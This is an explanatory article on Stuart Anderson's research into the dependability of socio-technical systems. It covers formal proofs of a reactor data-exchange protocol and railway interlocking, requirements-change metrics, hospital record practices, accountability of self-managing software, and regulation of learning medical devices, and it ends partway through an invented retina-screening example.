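# Stuart Anderson's research on the dependability of socio-technical systems

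## What does it mean for a whole system to be dependable, and how did Anderson come to study it?

Stuart Anderson is a computer scientist and Professor of Dependable Systems at the University of Edinburgh. He studies when people are justified in trusting computer systems in hospitals, power stations, air traffic control and similar settings, and how anyone could tell. He began with mathematical proofs about safety-critical software, whose failure can injure or kill, and later turned to the organisations that use it. Nearly all of his work is joint, much of it with sociologists, psychologists and statisticians.

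Anderson took his first degree in computer science at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh in 1974 and stayed on as a doctoral student, research associate and then lecturer. He never submitted a thesis because, he writes in his *Curriculum Vitae*, a research post had changed his interests. His early papers, with R. C. Backhouse, were about repairing syntax errors, so that a program that processes other programs can continue after finding a mistake. In 1982 he took a year's leave to join the Programming Methodology Group at Gothenburg, under Bengt Nordström and Jan Smith. The group worked on type theory, a branch of logic in which a program and the proof of its correctness can be written in the same language. He moved to the University of Edinburgh in October 1986 and became a professor there in August 2011.

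Anderson's interest in organisations goes back further than those dates suggest. He says that he has worked closely since 1982 with Donald MacKenzie, Robin Williams and other Edinburgh researchers in the social study of technology. His stated goal is systems that "evidently justify the trust we put in them". The word "evidently" matters because Anderson wants the grounds for trust to be open to inspection. A system may deserve trust even though nobody can show that it does, and people may be content with one that does not deserve it.

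Anderson writes that research like his, which crosses disciplines and deals with particular industries, is hard to publish in the leading journals. He says his influence has come mainly through work with companies and through former students and researchers who went into industry. That is plausible, but outsiders would find this kind of influence difficult to measure.

Two other researchers named Anderson also worked on dependable systems. Tom Anderson was a computer scientist at Newcastle, and Ross Anderson, a computer security specialist, wrote *The Dependability of Complex Socio-technical Systems* (2011), whose title could be mistaken for one of Stuart's.

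### Dependability, and where the system ends

Dependability is the degree to which a system justifies the trust placed in it. It covers reliability, safety, security and availability, and a system can have some of these without the others. For example, a cash machine is available but unreliable if it is always in service and pays out the wrong sum.

Cliff Jones and Brian Randell, two Newcastle computer scientists, defined dependability more exactly in the opening chapter of *Structure for Dependability* (2006), which Besnard, Gacek and Jones edited. Their qualitative definition is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Their other definition provides a test, by which a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than its users can accept. A dependable system can therefore still fail sometimes, and a service that gives correct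 results in 99.999% of uses may be dependable enough for one purpose but not for another.

In their vocabulary, a failure is an externally visible departure from what the system is supposed to do. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. If a clinical laboratory makes a mistake over a blood sample but corrects it before the result goes to the doctor, it has had an error without a failure. If the wrong result goes out, the laboratory has failed, and its failure becomes a fault in the larger system that treats the patient.

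Whether a system has failed depends on where one draws its boundary. Suppose a tax office's computer calculates a bill ten times too high, and a clerk notices and withdraws it. The computer has failed, but the tax office has not. Jones and Randell attribute most confusion about system failures to people talking about different systems without realising it.

In Anderson's work, a socio-technical system consists of people, their organisation and their technology, which together do a job. Examples include the tax office and a hospital ward. Anderson sees the human organisation as both "a powerful source of resilience" and a significant source of failure in such a system.

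A single act can both make a system more resilient and introduce an error. Dobson, Sommerville and Dewsbury, in their *Introduction* to a 2007 book on responsibility, describe a ward sister whose computer system will not let her reserve an empty bed for a patient due later in the day. She gets round this by not recording that the bed has become free. The patient gets the bed because she has made up for a gap in the software, which is a form of resilience. But the hospital's count of free beds is now wrong, and someone elsewhere may turn a patient away because of it. An engineer who examined only the software would find that it worked as specified, and a manager who examined only the count would conclude that the nurse was careless, so both would miss how the gap in the software led to the wrong count.

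The example also shows that the engineering definition of failure is hard to apply to people. A failure is a departure from intended function, and the sister and the bed manager do not intend quite the same thing. Jones and Randell recognise this problem. They write that when two parties disagree about whether a system has failed, a higher system may decide, as an appeal court does; otherwise the parties must agree, or one of them must force a decision.

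### An invented example

An example with invented figures shows how much the person can affect a system's dependability. A detector and a person both check welds for faults. The detector misses 10% of the faults, and the person, working alone, misses 20%. If the person accepts every correct alert, the pair miss a fault only when both of them miss it.

Suppose the detector misses 100 of 1,000 real cases. If the person's misses are independent of the detector's, the person overlooks a fifth of those 100, and the pair miss 20 cases, or 2%. But the person may come to rely on the detector and look less carefully where it flags nothing. If they then miss 70 of the 100, the pair miss 7%, three and a half times as many, even though the software is unchanged.

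In symbols:

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(person misses, given that the detector misses)

The first factor stays at 0.10 while the second rises from 0.20 to 0.70. Testing the detector or the person alone cannot reveal the change, because the second factor describes the two working together. The change might not alarm anyone, since at 7% the pair still do better than either alone, and a manager who remembered the old 20% would probably be pleased.

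The pair could also arrive at 7% without over-reliance, because the person and the detector may find the same cases hard. Suppose someone examines every weld before seeing the detector's output and misses 200 of the 1,000. If 70 of those are among the 100 that the detector misses, the pair's result is the same. Telling this person to rely less on the machine would not help, but a detector with different blind spots might help a good deal. The general rule, according to Jones and Randell, is that one can combine components to get a more dependable whole, provided there is enough diversity among them.

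The assumption about alerts is optimistic, because a person who has seen many false alarms may start to dismiss correct ones. The pair would then miss more than these figures show.

Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Gillian Hardstone, Luciana D'Adderio and Robin Williams compared two organisations that used the same technology with very different levels of reliability. Graham Button, who introduces their study in *Trust in Technology* (2006), a collection from Clarke, Hardstone and colleagues, concludes that the technology's dependability is a consequence of the organisational circumstances. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two cases. The comparison does show that nobody could have rated the technology's dependability without knowing who would use it, but not how much any one feature of the organisations contributed to the difference.

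### DIRC

The study came out of the Dependability Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration, or DIRC, a project of five British universities (City, Edinburgh, Lancaster, Newcastle and York) that ran from July 2000 to June 2006. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body, funded it. According to the University of York's account in *INDEED*, DIRC's premise was that dependability is a socio-technical property, meaning that it belongs to a computing system together with the settings in which people buy, develop and use it. The project therefore had computer scientists work with psychologists, sociologists and statisticians.

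Anderson led the Edinburgh part of DIRC. He gives the total budget as £7,331,719, of which Edinburgh had £1.5 million. During the project's first year, Times Higher Education had reported a figure of £6.8 million in *Project to rethink software design* (2001). By his account, DIRC was one of five collaborations funded from over 120 proposals, and the final review rated it internationally leading.

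Its research ran in themes. Each had a home at one of the sites and a leader of its own, under a project director, according to *Modelling in Practice*, a chapter that takes the making of its own book as a case study. Several of the themes had their centre outside Edinburgh:

- Timing was the focus at York, where Alan Burns led the work, as the University of York notes in *DIRC*.
- Diversity, the property on which the invented example turns, is the label that the Centre for Software Reliability attaches to *DIRC* (2004). The centre belongs to City University, and Bev Littlewood led its £1.2 million share.
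- Structure, meaning the way in which a system's parts fit together and can stop one another's errors from spreading, was the subject of the book that Besnard, Gacek and Jones edited at Newcastle.
- Organisational culture and trust, and human interaction in real-time systems, were the two strands behind *Trust in Technology*, whose contributors came mostly from Lancaster and Edinburgh.

Michael Harrison of York gave Times Higher Education an example of how the psychologists could help. Air traffic controllers guide each aircraft individually when the sky is nearly empty, but switch to stacking them when it is full. A designer who has watched only one of these strategies will build a tool that doesn't suit the other. Automation can make things worse if it takes over a task without the operator's knowledge, since the operator may then enter the wrong command.

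At Edinburgh, the project brought together Anderson's colleagues in informatics and the sociologists he had known for years. In *Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration on Dependability*, ISSTI, the university's institute for the social study of science and technology, names D'Adderio, MacKenzie and Williams as its researchers on the project. MacKenzie worked on the stability of global financial markets, which are not usually thought of as safety-critical systems. Others did fieldwork in hospitals, and DIRC also studied computer-aided mammography, where a human reader and a detector share the work.

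Engineers had mostly studied dependability in nuclear plants, air traffic control and aircraft cockpits. According to Button, DIRC's two main innovations were to study it in ordinary workplaces too, and to count users and their organisation as part of the system. The project included ordinary workplaces because a firm's survival may depend on its accounting system even if nobody's life does. The researchers in *Trust in Technology* went to a steelworks, a maker of diesel engines and the homes of older people who used assistive devices.

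Button also reports a finding that is hard to reconcile with the engineering definition. In a large hospital trust in the north of England, Karen Clarke and colleagues found systems that would fail a formal test of dependability because they returned false information, yet staff trusted them and used them well enough to get the work done. This may show that the formal test is too narrow, since the staff knew the systems' shortcomings and allowed for them. It may also be a warning, because the knowledge needed to make those allowances is lost when experienced staff leave. Anderson's word "evidently" favours the more cautious reading, because it implies that someone must show the trust to be justified, even if it works in practice.

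### INDEED and the modelling of responsibility

A smaller project, Interdisciplinary Design and Evaluation of Dependability (INDEED), followed. It ran from July 2006 to December 2010 according to InDeED's *Overview*, although some of the universities' separate grants continued into 2011. York, City and Edinburgh carried on from DIRC, and St Andrews joined them. Anderson held the Edinburgh grant, worth £393,000.

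INDEED took over DIRC's work on time scales. A system contains processes that last microseconds and others that last days, and it is hard to reason about them together. For DIRC, Burns and Gordon Baxter at York developed a way to sort these processes into "time bands". On a scale of weeks, a hospital shift handover is a single moment, but on a scale of minutes it is an activity with several stages in which a message can easily get lost. The INDEED partners originally meant time bands to unify the whole project. They gave up that plan, which the University of St Andrews's *Final Report* calls inappropriate for work across all the partners. This suggests how hard it is to find one formal language for several disciplines.

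The project also continued the work on adaptation and diversity, aiming to measure how people adjust to automation. In the invented example, this would mean estimating how far the 20% rises towards 70% after the detector has been in use for a while. Another part of the project dealt with dependability cases, the evidence and arguments used to show that a system is fit for use. Among other things, the partners wanted to know why people trust a case more or less than its contents warrant.

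Responsibility was a theme in both projects. John Dobson and Ian Sommerville worked on it at Lancaster during DIRC, and Sommerville's group continued the work at St Andrews during INDEED, so this was not Edinburgh's theme either. The work starts from the idea that a description of behaviour is enough for a computer but leaves out why people do what they do. Dobson and colleagues therefore define the service that a socio-technical system provides as the discharge of responsibilities. A responsibility links two roles, the one that holds it and the one that gave it. The ward sister's responsibility to her incoming patient conflicts with her responsibility to the hospital, which explains her trick with the bed.

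They separate causal responsibility, the obligation to do something or prevent it, from consequential responsibility, the obligation to answer for the outcome. The two often fall on different people, as when a minister answers for a department's errors without having known about them. Causal responsibility fits the engineering vocabulary fairly well, since a neglected duty can count as a fault, but consequential responsibility does not, because the person who must answer may have had no part in the failure. It still affects design, because someone who will have to answer for a system has reason to want records of who did what.

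Sharing a causal responsibility can protect a system in the same way as a spare component. It can also weaken the system, because an action may happen twice or not at all if those who share the responsibility communicate badly.

The St Andrews group turned these ideas into a diagram notation, which it kept simple so that people in industry would use it. A model consists of responsibilities, the agents who hold them, and the resources the agents need. The analyst then goes through the model with a method adapted from HAZOPS, a chemical industry procedure in which a team takes each step of a process and asks what would follow if it came late, went wrong or did not happen. For a flood plan, the team might ask who warns the residents of a street if the police believe the council is doing it.

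The group applied the notation to plans for floods and nuclear emergencies, to electronic voting and to national infrastructure. It also found an unexpected use for responsibility models when an organisation buys a finished software package. The organisation can no longer choose the package's functions, but a model can still show what information each person will need from it. These were the group's own demonstrations, and they show that the notation can describe real plans and reveal gaps, but not that organisations with such models fail less often.

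## Why did the work move from proving software correct to studying organisations?

Anderson says his work moved towards organisations because an organisation largely determines which possible failures get attention, and because many failures come from poor communication between specialists. The change was gradual. In 1989 his group had a grant called "Mathematically Proven Safety Software", and by 1992 it had another for studying the social processes behind such systems. He never gave up mathematical proof, and in 2010 he was still publishing mathematical work on how well one computer can detect that another has crashed.

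### A protocol for a nuclear reactor

Anderson and Bruns (1994), in *The Formalization and Analysis of a Communications Protocol*, examined MSMIE, a set of rules for exchanging data between processors through shared memory. Its designers intended it for uses such as nuclear safety systems. According to Klata and Bułak, in *Multiprocessor Shared-Memory Information Exchange*, Westinghouse developed it, and the computer system that supervises the Sizewell B reactor in England uses it. The 1994 paper is therefore the Sizewell B analysis that Anderson lists among his industrial work. The British Rail analysis is in a thesis by his student Matthew Morley.

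In MSMIE, a processor called the slave writes values and others called masters read them. A master must never read a half-written value, and any delay must be short and of fixed length. If each processor locked the memory for as long as it was reading or writing, no master would see a half-written value, but the waits would be unpredictable. The protocol therefore has three areas of memory, called buffers, and a processor locks them only for the moment it takes to change their labels. The labels are "slave" for the buffer where the slave is writing, "newest" for the latest complete value, "master" for the buffer that masters are reading, and "idle". The rules are:

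- When the slave finishes a value, any older "newest" buffer becomes idle and the buffer with the new value becomes "newest". The slave then moves to an idle buffer.
- When a master starts reading, it joins the "master" buffer if there is one. Otherwise the "newest" buffer becomes the "master" buffer.
- When the last master leaves, its buffer becomes idle if a newer value is waiting. If not, it becomes "newest" again.

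To check such rules, Anderson and Bruns described the protocol in CCS, a notation for processes that run side by side and interact. They then wrote the properties they wanted the protocol to have in a logic called the modal mu-calculus, and automated part of the analysis with a program called the Concurrency Workbench.

Klata and Bułak go through a similar analysis of the protocol in more detail. They model each buffer, the count of readers and the lock as small processes, and combine them. They also write a simpler model that keeps only the behaviour visible from outside, and establish that the two models match in this respect. The simpler one is easier to check. One requirement is that the slave can always write, which in the mu-calculus looks like this:

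νX.(⟨write⟩true ∧ [−]X)

The condition is that a write is possible now and will still be possible after any sequence of steps the system can take. The protocol satisfies this condition.

But Anderson and Bruns showed that it lacks an important liveness property, a guarantee that something desirable eventually happens. Klata and Bułak describe a failure of this kind, in which the masters may keep reading forever without any of them reaching a newly written value. The rules allow the following sequence, in which the letters stand for successive values.

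| Event | Buffer 1 | Buffer 2 | Buffer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master 1 is reading A while the slave writes B | master (A) | slave (B) | idle |
| The slave finishes B and starts C | master (A) | newest (B) | slave (C) |
| Master 2 starts reading and joins Master 1 | master (A) | newest (B) | slave (C) |
| Master 1 leaves, but Master 2 is still reading | master (A) | newest (B) | slave (C) |
| The slave finishes C and starts D | master (A) | slave (D) | newest (C) |
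| Master 1 returns and joins Master 2 | master (A) | slave (D) | newest (C) |

If the masters keep overlapping in this way, they read A for ever. Every processor has followed the rules and none has read a half-written value, but the masters are working from an old reading. Ordinary testing could easily miss this problem because it depends on the timing of several processors.

Anderson and Bruns note that the system checks additional constraints in actual operation to avoid such problems, so the finding does not mean that the reactor ran on old readings. They also designed a modified protocol and showed that it has the missing property without those checks. In the corrected version that Klata and Bułak present, a fourth buffer lets one master move on to the newest value while another finishes with the old one.

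Klata and Bułak's model contains the labels but not the data, so they cannot use it to prove that masters never read half-written values. They argue for that informally, from the rule that the slave never writes in a buffer that masters are reading. A proof about a design also gives little assurance about a program that departs from it. Glenn Bruns met this difficulty when he modelled a railway system on his own, and in *A Case Study in Safety-Critical Design* he reports special problems in showing that what he had proved would hold in every implementation.

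### British Rail's signals

Morley studied Solid State Interlocking, a computer system that controls railway signals and points. The system consists of general software and "geographic data", which encode the control logic for a particular stretch of track. A mistake in the data can therefore be as dangerous as a mistake in the program.

In *Modelling British Rail's Interlocking Logic*, Morley (1991) first translated the data for a simple signalling scheme into CCS. Morley (1996) explains in *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design* that this model was too detailed for proving properties of larger schemes. He instead showed that a safety property holds at the start and that no command can take the system from a state where it holds to one where it doesn't. This is enough to prove that the property always holds, so he didn't have to search every possible state. Morley built a prototype that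 carried out the proofs automatically.

He also examined the messages that neighbouring interlockings exchange when a train's route crosses the boundary between them, and found "moderately serious design flaws". The dangers he considered included derailment on a partly set route. His models allowed for late, lost and duplicate messages, so he could identify the conditions under which the faults could occur. He then proved that a simple design change would remove them with negligible loss of performance.

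These good results make it hard to argue that Anderson's group turned to organisations because proof had failed. Other researchers have since taken the approach further. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes SafeCap, a set of tools for checking the same kind of signalling program, designed to overcome the main barriers to industrial use.

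### When the requirements change

A proof needs a fixed statement of what the system should do. Anderson and Massimo Felici, another of his doctoral students, studied what happens to that statement during a real project. The project involved safety-critical aircraft software that had to meet the strictest level of DO-178B, an aviation software standard. Felici's *Observational Models of Requirements Evolution* (2004) gives the fullest account and includes material from their joint papers.

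The supplier had recorded every requirement it added, deleted or modified over 22 releases. The requirements covered eight functions of the software. Their number rose, partly because the people involved came to understand the system better and split broad requirements into smaller, more precise ones. They also discovered requirements they had missed, often during design or testing.

An existing measure, the Requirements Maturity Index (RMI), gives the share of requirements left after subtracting the latest release's changes. It ignores everything that happened earlier. Anderson and Felici (2002), in *Quantitative Aspects of Requirements Evolution*, therefore proposed two alternatives, the Requirements Stability Index (RSI) and the Historical Requirements Maturity Index (HRMI):

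RMI = (T − C) / T

RSI = (T − H) / T

HRMI = (T − H/n) / T

Here T is the current number of requirements, C the number of changes in the latest release, H the number of changes in all releases so far, and n the number of releases. Suppose a system has 500 requirements after 20 releases, with 50 changes in the latest release and 600 in total. Its RMI is 0.90, its HRMI is 0.94 and its RSI is −0.20. The first two make the project look nearly finished, but the RSI is negative because there have been more changes than requirements. This doesn't mean that every requirement has changed, since a few may have changed many times.

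In the aircraft project the RSI fell steadily, but the changes were uneven across functions. The function that described the hardware architecture changed very little, and only in an early release. Two others had a negative RSI by the end. Functions that changed a lot early on tended to change less later, and vice versa. Felici also counted how often a single problem report led to changes in two functions, as a sign that they depended on each other. The most closely linked pair shared nine such reports.

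Changing requirements make a proof less useful in two ways. Suppose engineers have proved that a program meets its specification, and the customer then adds a requirement. The proof remains valid for the original program, but it does not cover the new requirement. Once the engineers alter the program to meet that requirement, it may no longer meet the original specification. In the aircraft project, any change that affected certified software meant repeating the entire verification. Some changes were harmless because they affected only documents or code that the supplier did not deliver.

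Better tools can reduce this effort. If a proof runs automatically, as in Morley's prototype, engineers can rerun it whenever the data change. But automation does not help them discover missing or wrong requirements, which in this project they often found only by building and testing the system. Requirements can also keep changing after the system enters service. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, studied seven spacecraft whose software requirements changed after launch because of problems in operation.

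Felici recognises that the measures also have a weakness. If one firm modifies a requirement where another would delete it and add a new one, the same edit counts as one change in the first firm and two in the second. Rewording a sentence for clarity also counts as a change, just as adding a safety function does. In *Controlling Requirements Evolution* (2000), Anderson and Felici had already reported problems with using such measures to control change. Interpreting the numbers requires knowing how people in the firm record their work.

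### What staff mean by a category

The same problem arises with patient records. During DIRC, Anderson's group used ethnography (long, close observation of people at their ordinary work) to study how NHS staff used the categories in their patient information systems. Anderson, Gillian Hardstone, Rob Procter and Robin Williams wrote a chapter, *Down in the (Data)base(ment)*, about configuring such systems, which means fitting them to a particular organisation.

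The way staff use categories matters. Suppose two clinics have the same software, which offers "cancelled" and "did not attend" as reasons for a missed appointment. After two entries of "did not attend", it sends the patient back to the family doctor. Each clinic has 100 missed appointments, and in 40 of them the patient phoned an hour beforehand. The first clinic records all 100 as "did not attend". The second records the 40 as "cancelled", because its staff think it unfair to remove someone who rang. A manager who compares the "did not attend" totals, 100 and 60, will conclude that the second clinic's patients are more reliable, although both groups behaved the same way.

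As with the ward sister's unrecorded bed, the software has worked correctly but the record misleads someone elsewhere. The manager could make the figures comparable by imposing a single definition. But the second clinic's staff would then lose their way of protecting patients and might look for another, perhaps one that distorted the records more.

This matters more as health services combine data from many places, because people who use the combined data are unlikely to know the local habits behind them. *The Development of Data Infrastructures for eHealth* (2009), which Anderson co-wrote, examines such infrastructures from a socio-technical perspective. Anderson reports that the work on classification changed practice at the study site in Lothian, but he does not say by how much or whether the records became more accurate.

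### Teaching people to read mammograms

Anderson's group also used observation to help design a computer-based system for training people who read mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. The group had a £300,000 grant for the system from 2007 to 2010, when Scotland was switching from film to digital images. By Anderson's account, detailed ethnographic work went into the design.

*Scoring Systems in Computer-Based Training for Digital Mammography* (2010), by Paul Taylor, Mark Hartswood and colleagues, including Anderson, is about a design problem: how to score a trainee's answers. The obvious method, asking whether the trainee would call the woman back for more tests, gives full marks to a trainee who misses a tumour but calls her back because of a harmless shadow elsewhere. The software could instead ask trainees to mark the suspicious spot, but then it would need a rule for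 how close is close enough. Observing experienced readers can help designers make such choices, because it shows what the readers look for and how they explain their judgements to each other.

The bibliography *Stuart Anderson* lists two later papers on mammography training. The 2012 paper concerns the difficulty of moving and reusing data for training. A hospital takes a mammogram to care for one woman, but a teacher who wants to use it needs information that isn't in the image, such as whether she had cancer. A biopsy can confirm that she did, but a "normal" result is provisional until later screening because a reader may have missed something. Readers also compare new images with older ones, which the training set may lack. The hospital must protect the woman's privacy, but if it removes too much of her history, the original decision may no longer make sense. The 2013 paper treats the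 training as a case of people learning together at work.

Anderson says that users regarded the tool as a success and that it was likely to become part of Scottish training. That is encouraging, but users can like a training tool that does not improve their work. A stronger test would compare how many cancers readers find, and how many healthy women they call back, with and without the training.

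### Can field studies provide guarantees?

An engineer may reasonably object that studies like these are too local. Close observation in Lothian might explain exactly why one hospital's records mislead people, but it would not give a failure rate for a hospital in Leeds. A proof gives an exact answer to a narrower question. *Verification & Formal Methods* defines verification as confirming that a design in a formal notation has a specified property. A regulator can ask for that property, but it's much less clear how it should use a long description of how clerks work with a menu.

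The usual explanation, which is correct but incomplete, is that the two kinds of research answer different questions, so neither can replace the other. Researchers have studied railway interlocking in both ways. Morley analysed its data and messages. *Human Error in the Design of a Safety-Critical System* (Shryane, 2003) began with an analysis of the designers' tasks and studied the mistakes they make. A proof can show that a data file has a given safety property, however the engineers wrote it. Research on the engineers can show where errors enter and why colleagues overlook them, including errors in the choice of properties to prove.

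But someone must still combine the proof with the field research to decide whether the railway is safe enough to run. A proof shows that a property holds if certain assumptions do. Field research can test those assumptions, but it is much better at refuting them than at confirming them. If a proof assumes that staff always follow a certain procedure, a single shift on which they skip it refutes the assumption. If a researcher watches 100 shifts and sees no lapse, the true lapse rate could still be as high as about 3%, which may be far too high for a safety-critical system. That figure is the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level, and it assumes that the shifts are independent and that nobody behaves better because of the observer.

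The objection is therefore correct about guarantees, at least for studies of this size, but field studies can still help engineers. If researchers find that an assumption is doubtful, engineers can try to design a system that doesn't need it, much as Anderson and Bruns changed their protocol so that it didn't rely on additional checks. Field research can also show what to measure. Nobody could estimate the true rate of missed appointments in the two invented clinics without first learning that their staff used the categories differently.

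### How adopting a technology changes the risks

Anderson and Felici later wrote *Emerging Technological Risk*, which Springer published in 2012 (dblp bibliographic record, *Stuart Anderson*). While they were writing it, Anderson described its subject as risk in socio-technical systems and called the book a major output of DIRC.

Felici's thesis contains an earlier account of how such systems change, drawing on a model by Bergman and colleagues. In this model, an organisation's present arrangements are the result of solving earlier social, technical and economic problems. People with influence choose which problems to work on next and agree on a new system to deal with them. The new system becomes part of the arrangements from which the next change starts. On this view, requirements are a record of what people agreed to treat as a problem, and they change as the people involved negotiate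 and learn.

This suggests that risk can arise in two ways when an organisation adopts a technology. The requirements may omit some problems because the people affected have no say in choosing the technology. The new system may also remove a solution that nobody had recognised as one. For example, nurses may use the margin of a paper chart to warn the next shift about a patient. If the hospital replaces the chart with a screen that has no margin, the records may be easier to read, but nurses may lose this way of passing on warnings.

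Engineers can include some of this in an ordinary risk assessment. Felici describes an earlier project, PROTEUS, which estimated the risk of a changing requirement from the likelihood of the change and its effect on the rest of the design. That works best for foreseeable changes, which a past record like the aircraft project's can help to identify. The lost warnings are harder to include because nobody had written down that the margin mattered.

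Felici argues that a better understanding of how systems evolve will make them more dependable. This is plausible, but the aircraft study does not establish it, because the study measured changes and not failures in service. A function whose requirements change often may be dangerous, or it may be the one that engineers have examined most carefully. To find out which, researchers would need to compare each function's history of changes with its later failures.

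## Who answers for a system that acts or changes by itself?

The ward sister who left an empty bed off the hospital's system could have explained why she did it. Software that acts without a command often does so without explanation, and if its maker keeps changing it, an explanation from last month may no longer be true. In 2003 Anderson and his colleagues published a paper on software that acts by itself, and in 2023 they published two on medical software that keeps changing.

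Anderson, Hartswood and colleagues wrote *Making Autonomic Computing Systems Accountable* (2003) in response to a research programme that IBM promoted in the early 2000s. Autonomic computing meant computer systems that configure, repair and protect themselves. In *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart describes the goal as systems that manage themselves according to high-level objectives that people specify. For example, a hospital administrator might require that staff can open any recent scan within two seconds. The software would then monitor response times, analyse any slowdown, and plan and carry out a remedy, using stored knowledge about the system. The programme's supporters expected such software first to collect information for administrators, then to advise them, and only later to make minor decisions itself.

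In the 2003 paper, accountability means making conduct understandable to the people dealing with it, as they deal with it, which is separate from blame and liability. This sense comes from ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people make their everyday actions intelligible to one another. Someone who stands up mid-conversation and says "I'll just get the door" has given an account as part of the action. Dourish and Button had already asked, in *On “Technomethodology”* (1998), how ethnomethodology could become part of the foundations of system design.

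Autonomic systems make this kind of accountability difficult because they break the link between a command and its effect. Suppose the hospital's software moves an old scan to a slower disk at two in the morning. At nine, a radiographer opens the scan and waits forty seconds. She has done nothing unusual, and the delay comes from the overnight move. Anderson and colleagues conclude that there is "no technological solution" to the problem, and that designers must engage with users to learn first-hand what it is like to be one.

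### Can a system explain itself?

Russell, Maglio and colleagues (2003) wrote in *Dealing with Ghosts* that autonomous action places heavy demands on a system's ability to explain what it is doing and why. The hospital's software could report that it had moved the scans because the fast disk was 85% full. But the radiographer wants to know whether the scan is intact and whether she should send the patient back to the ward, and the administrator wants to know which policy caused the move. The software could provide this information only if its designers had found out what each of them would ask.

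Some evidence suggests that designers guess wrongly. *Breaching the Future* (2019), a study of autonomous systems for the home, found that participants cared little about a system's inner workings. They wanted to hear the reasons for its visible behaviour before or during the action, not afterwards. People at home may want different things from people who run a data centre, so this is only indirect support for the 2003 paper. In *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems*, Barrett, Maglio and Kandogan of IBM carried out field studies of system administrators because they feared that automation might make systems harder to manage.

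Taken literally, though, the 2003 conclusion is too strong. Once designers know what users will ask, producing the answers is a technical and often difficult task. Designers also can't find out whether an explanation is true by talking to users. The radiographer may accept that the disk was full when the real cause was a faulty cable. An engineer can test the explanation by repeating the night's events with the disk half empty, and if the software still moves the scans, the explanation is wrong.

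Engagement also has practical limits. Like the fieldwork in Lothian, it is local, and users can't describe difficulties with behaviour that no system has yet shown.

In *&lt;username&gt;, I Need You!* (2005), Kaminski, Agrawal and colleagues read the 2003 paper as a call for transparency and accountability, and replied that these are "necessary, but not sufficient" for trust. They wanted an autonomic system to act more like a good subordinate, who works within known limits and asks for help beyond them. Their proposed software keeps a model of each person's skills, role and habits. If it has a reversible remedy and has recently bothered everyone concerned, it may act first and then send an email. If the matter is urgent and the remedy irreversible, it may ask by instant message before acting.

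This is a technological answer to part of the problem, but the software would treat silence after a notification as approval, when the radiographer may only have been with a patient. Kaminski and colleagues had not yet built the system, and they planned user studies to test whether the idea worked.

Four of Anderson's co-authors continued the argument without him in *Abstractions, accounts and grid usability* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2006). They studied the Grid, a scheme for sharing computing power in which users would not need to know where their programs ran or where their data was. They argued that users may be wary of giving up so much control, and gave examples of ways to help users and support staff understand what the system was doing. Those examples suggest that the 2003 group objected to technology designed without knowledge of its users, not to technical aids as such.

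Researchers are still working on technical methods. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) covers systems that explain their own adaptations and cites a 2022 design for smart homes that do so. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), engineers should plan for accountability from the start, partly because developers often have to explain a system's behaviour to show that it complies with the law. But it accepts that regulators, users and affected third parties may need different accounts in different forms, which is close to the 2003 argument.

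The more ambitious *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) asks what it would mean for a software agent to take part in accountability relationships, in which giving an account also shapes what the agent does next. It starts by reviewing how accountability works in human organisations, so even this technical programme depends on research about people. The 2003 conclusion holds up well if it means that technical methods are insufficient by themselves, but poorly if it means that they contribute little.

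### Regulating a product that learns

Explaining what a system did may not settle who must answer for it. A team at the University of Edinburgh that does not include Anderson has studied the "responsibility gap" that appears when an AI system acts without human direction. The university reports that the team published a handbook for organisations in 2025 and built a prototype tool for dialogue with people affected by AI decisions.

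Anderson's two joint papers from 2023 approach responsibility through the regulation of AI-enabled medical devices, which often consist only of software. The papers are *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance*, by Gilbert, Anderson and colleagues, and *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, by Li, Williams and two colleagues, including Anderson.

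Both papers draw on stakeholder workshops. Li and colleagues describe two, held online on 25 January and 27 April 2022, with regulators, academics and people from industry. Such workshops can reveal where experienced people get stuck. For example, participants complained that developers without a contract with an assessment body could wait a long time for answers to regulatory questions. But workshops can't show how common a problem is, or which rules keep patients safest. Most participants wanted international convergence, and they strongly preferred the American approach to approvals. However, developers gain from quicker approvals, and a group with more patients might have reached a different view.

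The main difficulty is that a manufacturer gathers safety evidence by testing a particular version of a product, but a product that learns improves by changing. After each change, the evidence describes a version no longer in use. The aircraft software in Felici's study had a similar problem, since changes to certified code meant repeating the verification. Medical AI may change much more often, and its performance also depends on how well the training data match the patients.

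Manufacturers have mostly avoided the problem by using machine learning to build a model and then freezing it before sale. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to existing evidence requirements. A frozen model is easier to test, but it can't adapt to a hospital's patients or equipment.

Total product life cycle regulation is meant to allow more change. Regulators continue to oversee a product as it is used and updated, and rely less on a single approval before sale. One of their tools is the predetermined change control plan, an idea from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As Gilbert and colleagues explain, the plan sets out which modifications the manufacturer may make and the method for making them. The regulator approves both in advance.

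The FDA also tried assessing both the company and the product. In 2017 it chose nine firms, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, for a pilot that focused on their "culture of quality". The pilot involved few devices, and the FDA lacked some of the legal powers it needed. Its 2022 report concluded that a new approach would require legislation. Gilbert and colleagues add that such schemes should give priority to smaller firms, which produce many of the innovations.

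### One update under two regimes

In an invented example, a program examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. Most clinics have bought new cameras, so the manufacturer retrains the program on images from those cameras, then tests the original and retrained versions on photographs of 1,000 patients who have the disease. The table shows how many cases each version finds.

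| Version | Old cameras (200 patients) | New cameras (800 patients) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on sale now | 180 (90%) | 720 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| 2, after retraining | 168 (84%) | 752 (94%) | 920 (92%) |
| 3, after a correction | 180 (90%) | 740 (92.5%) | 920 (92%) |

Version 2 is better overall but worse for patients at clinics with old cameras, assuming all three versions give the same number of false alarms.

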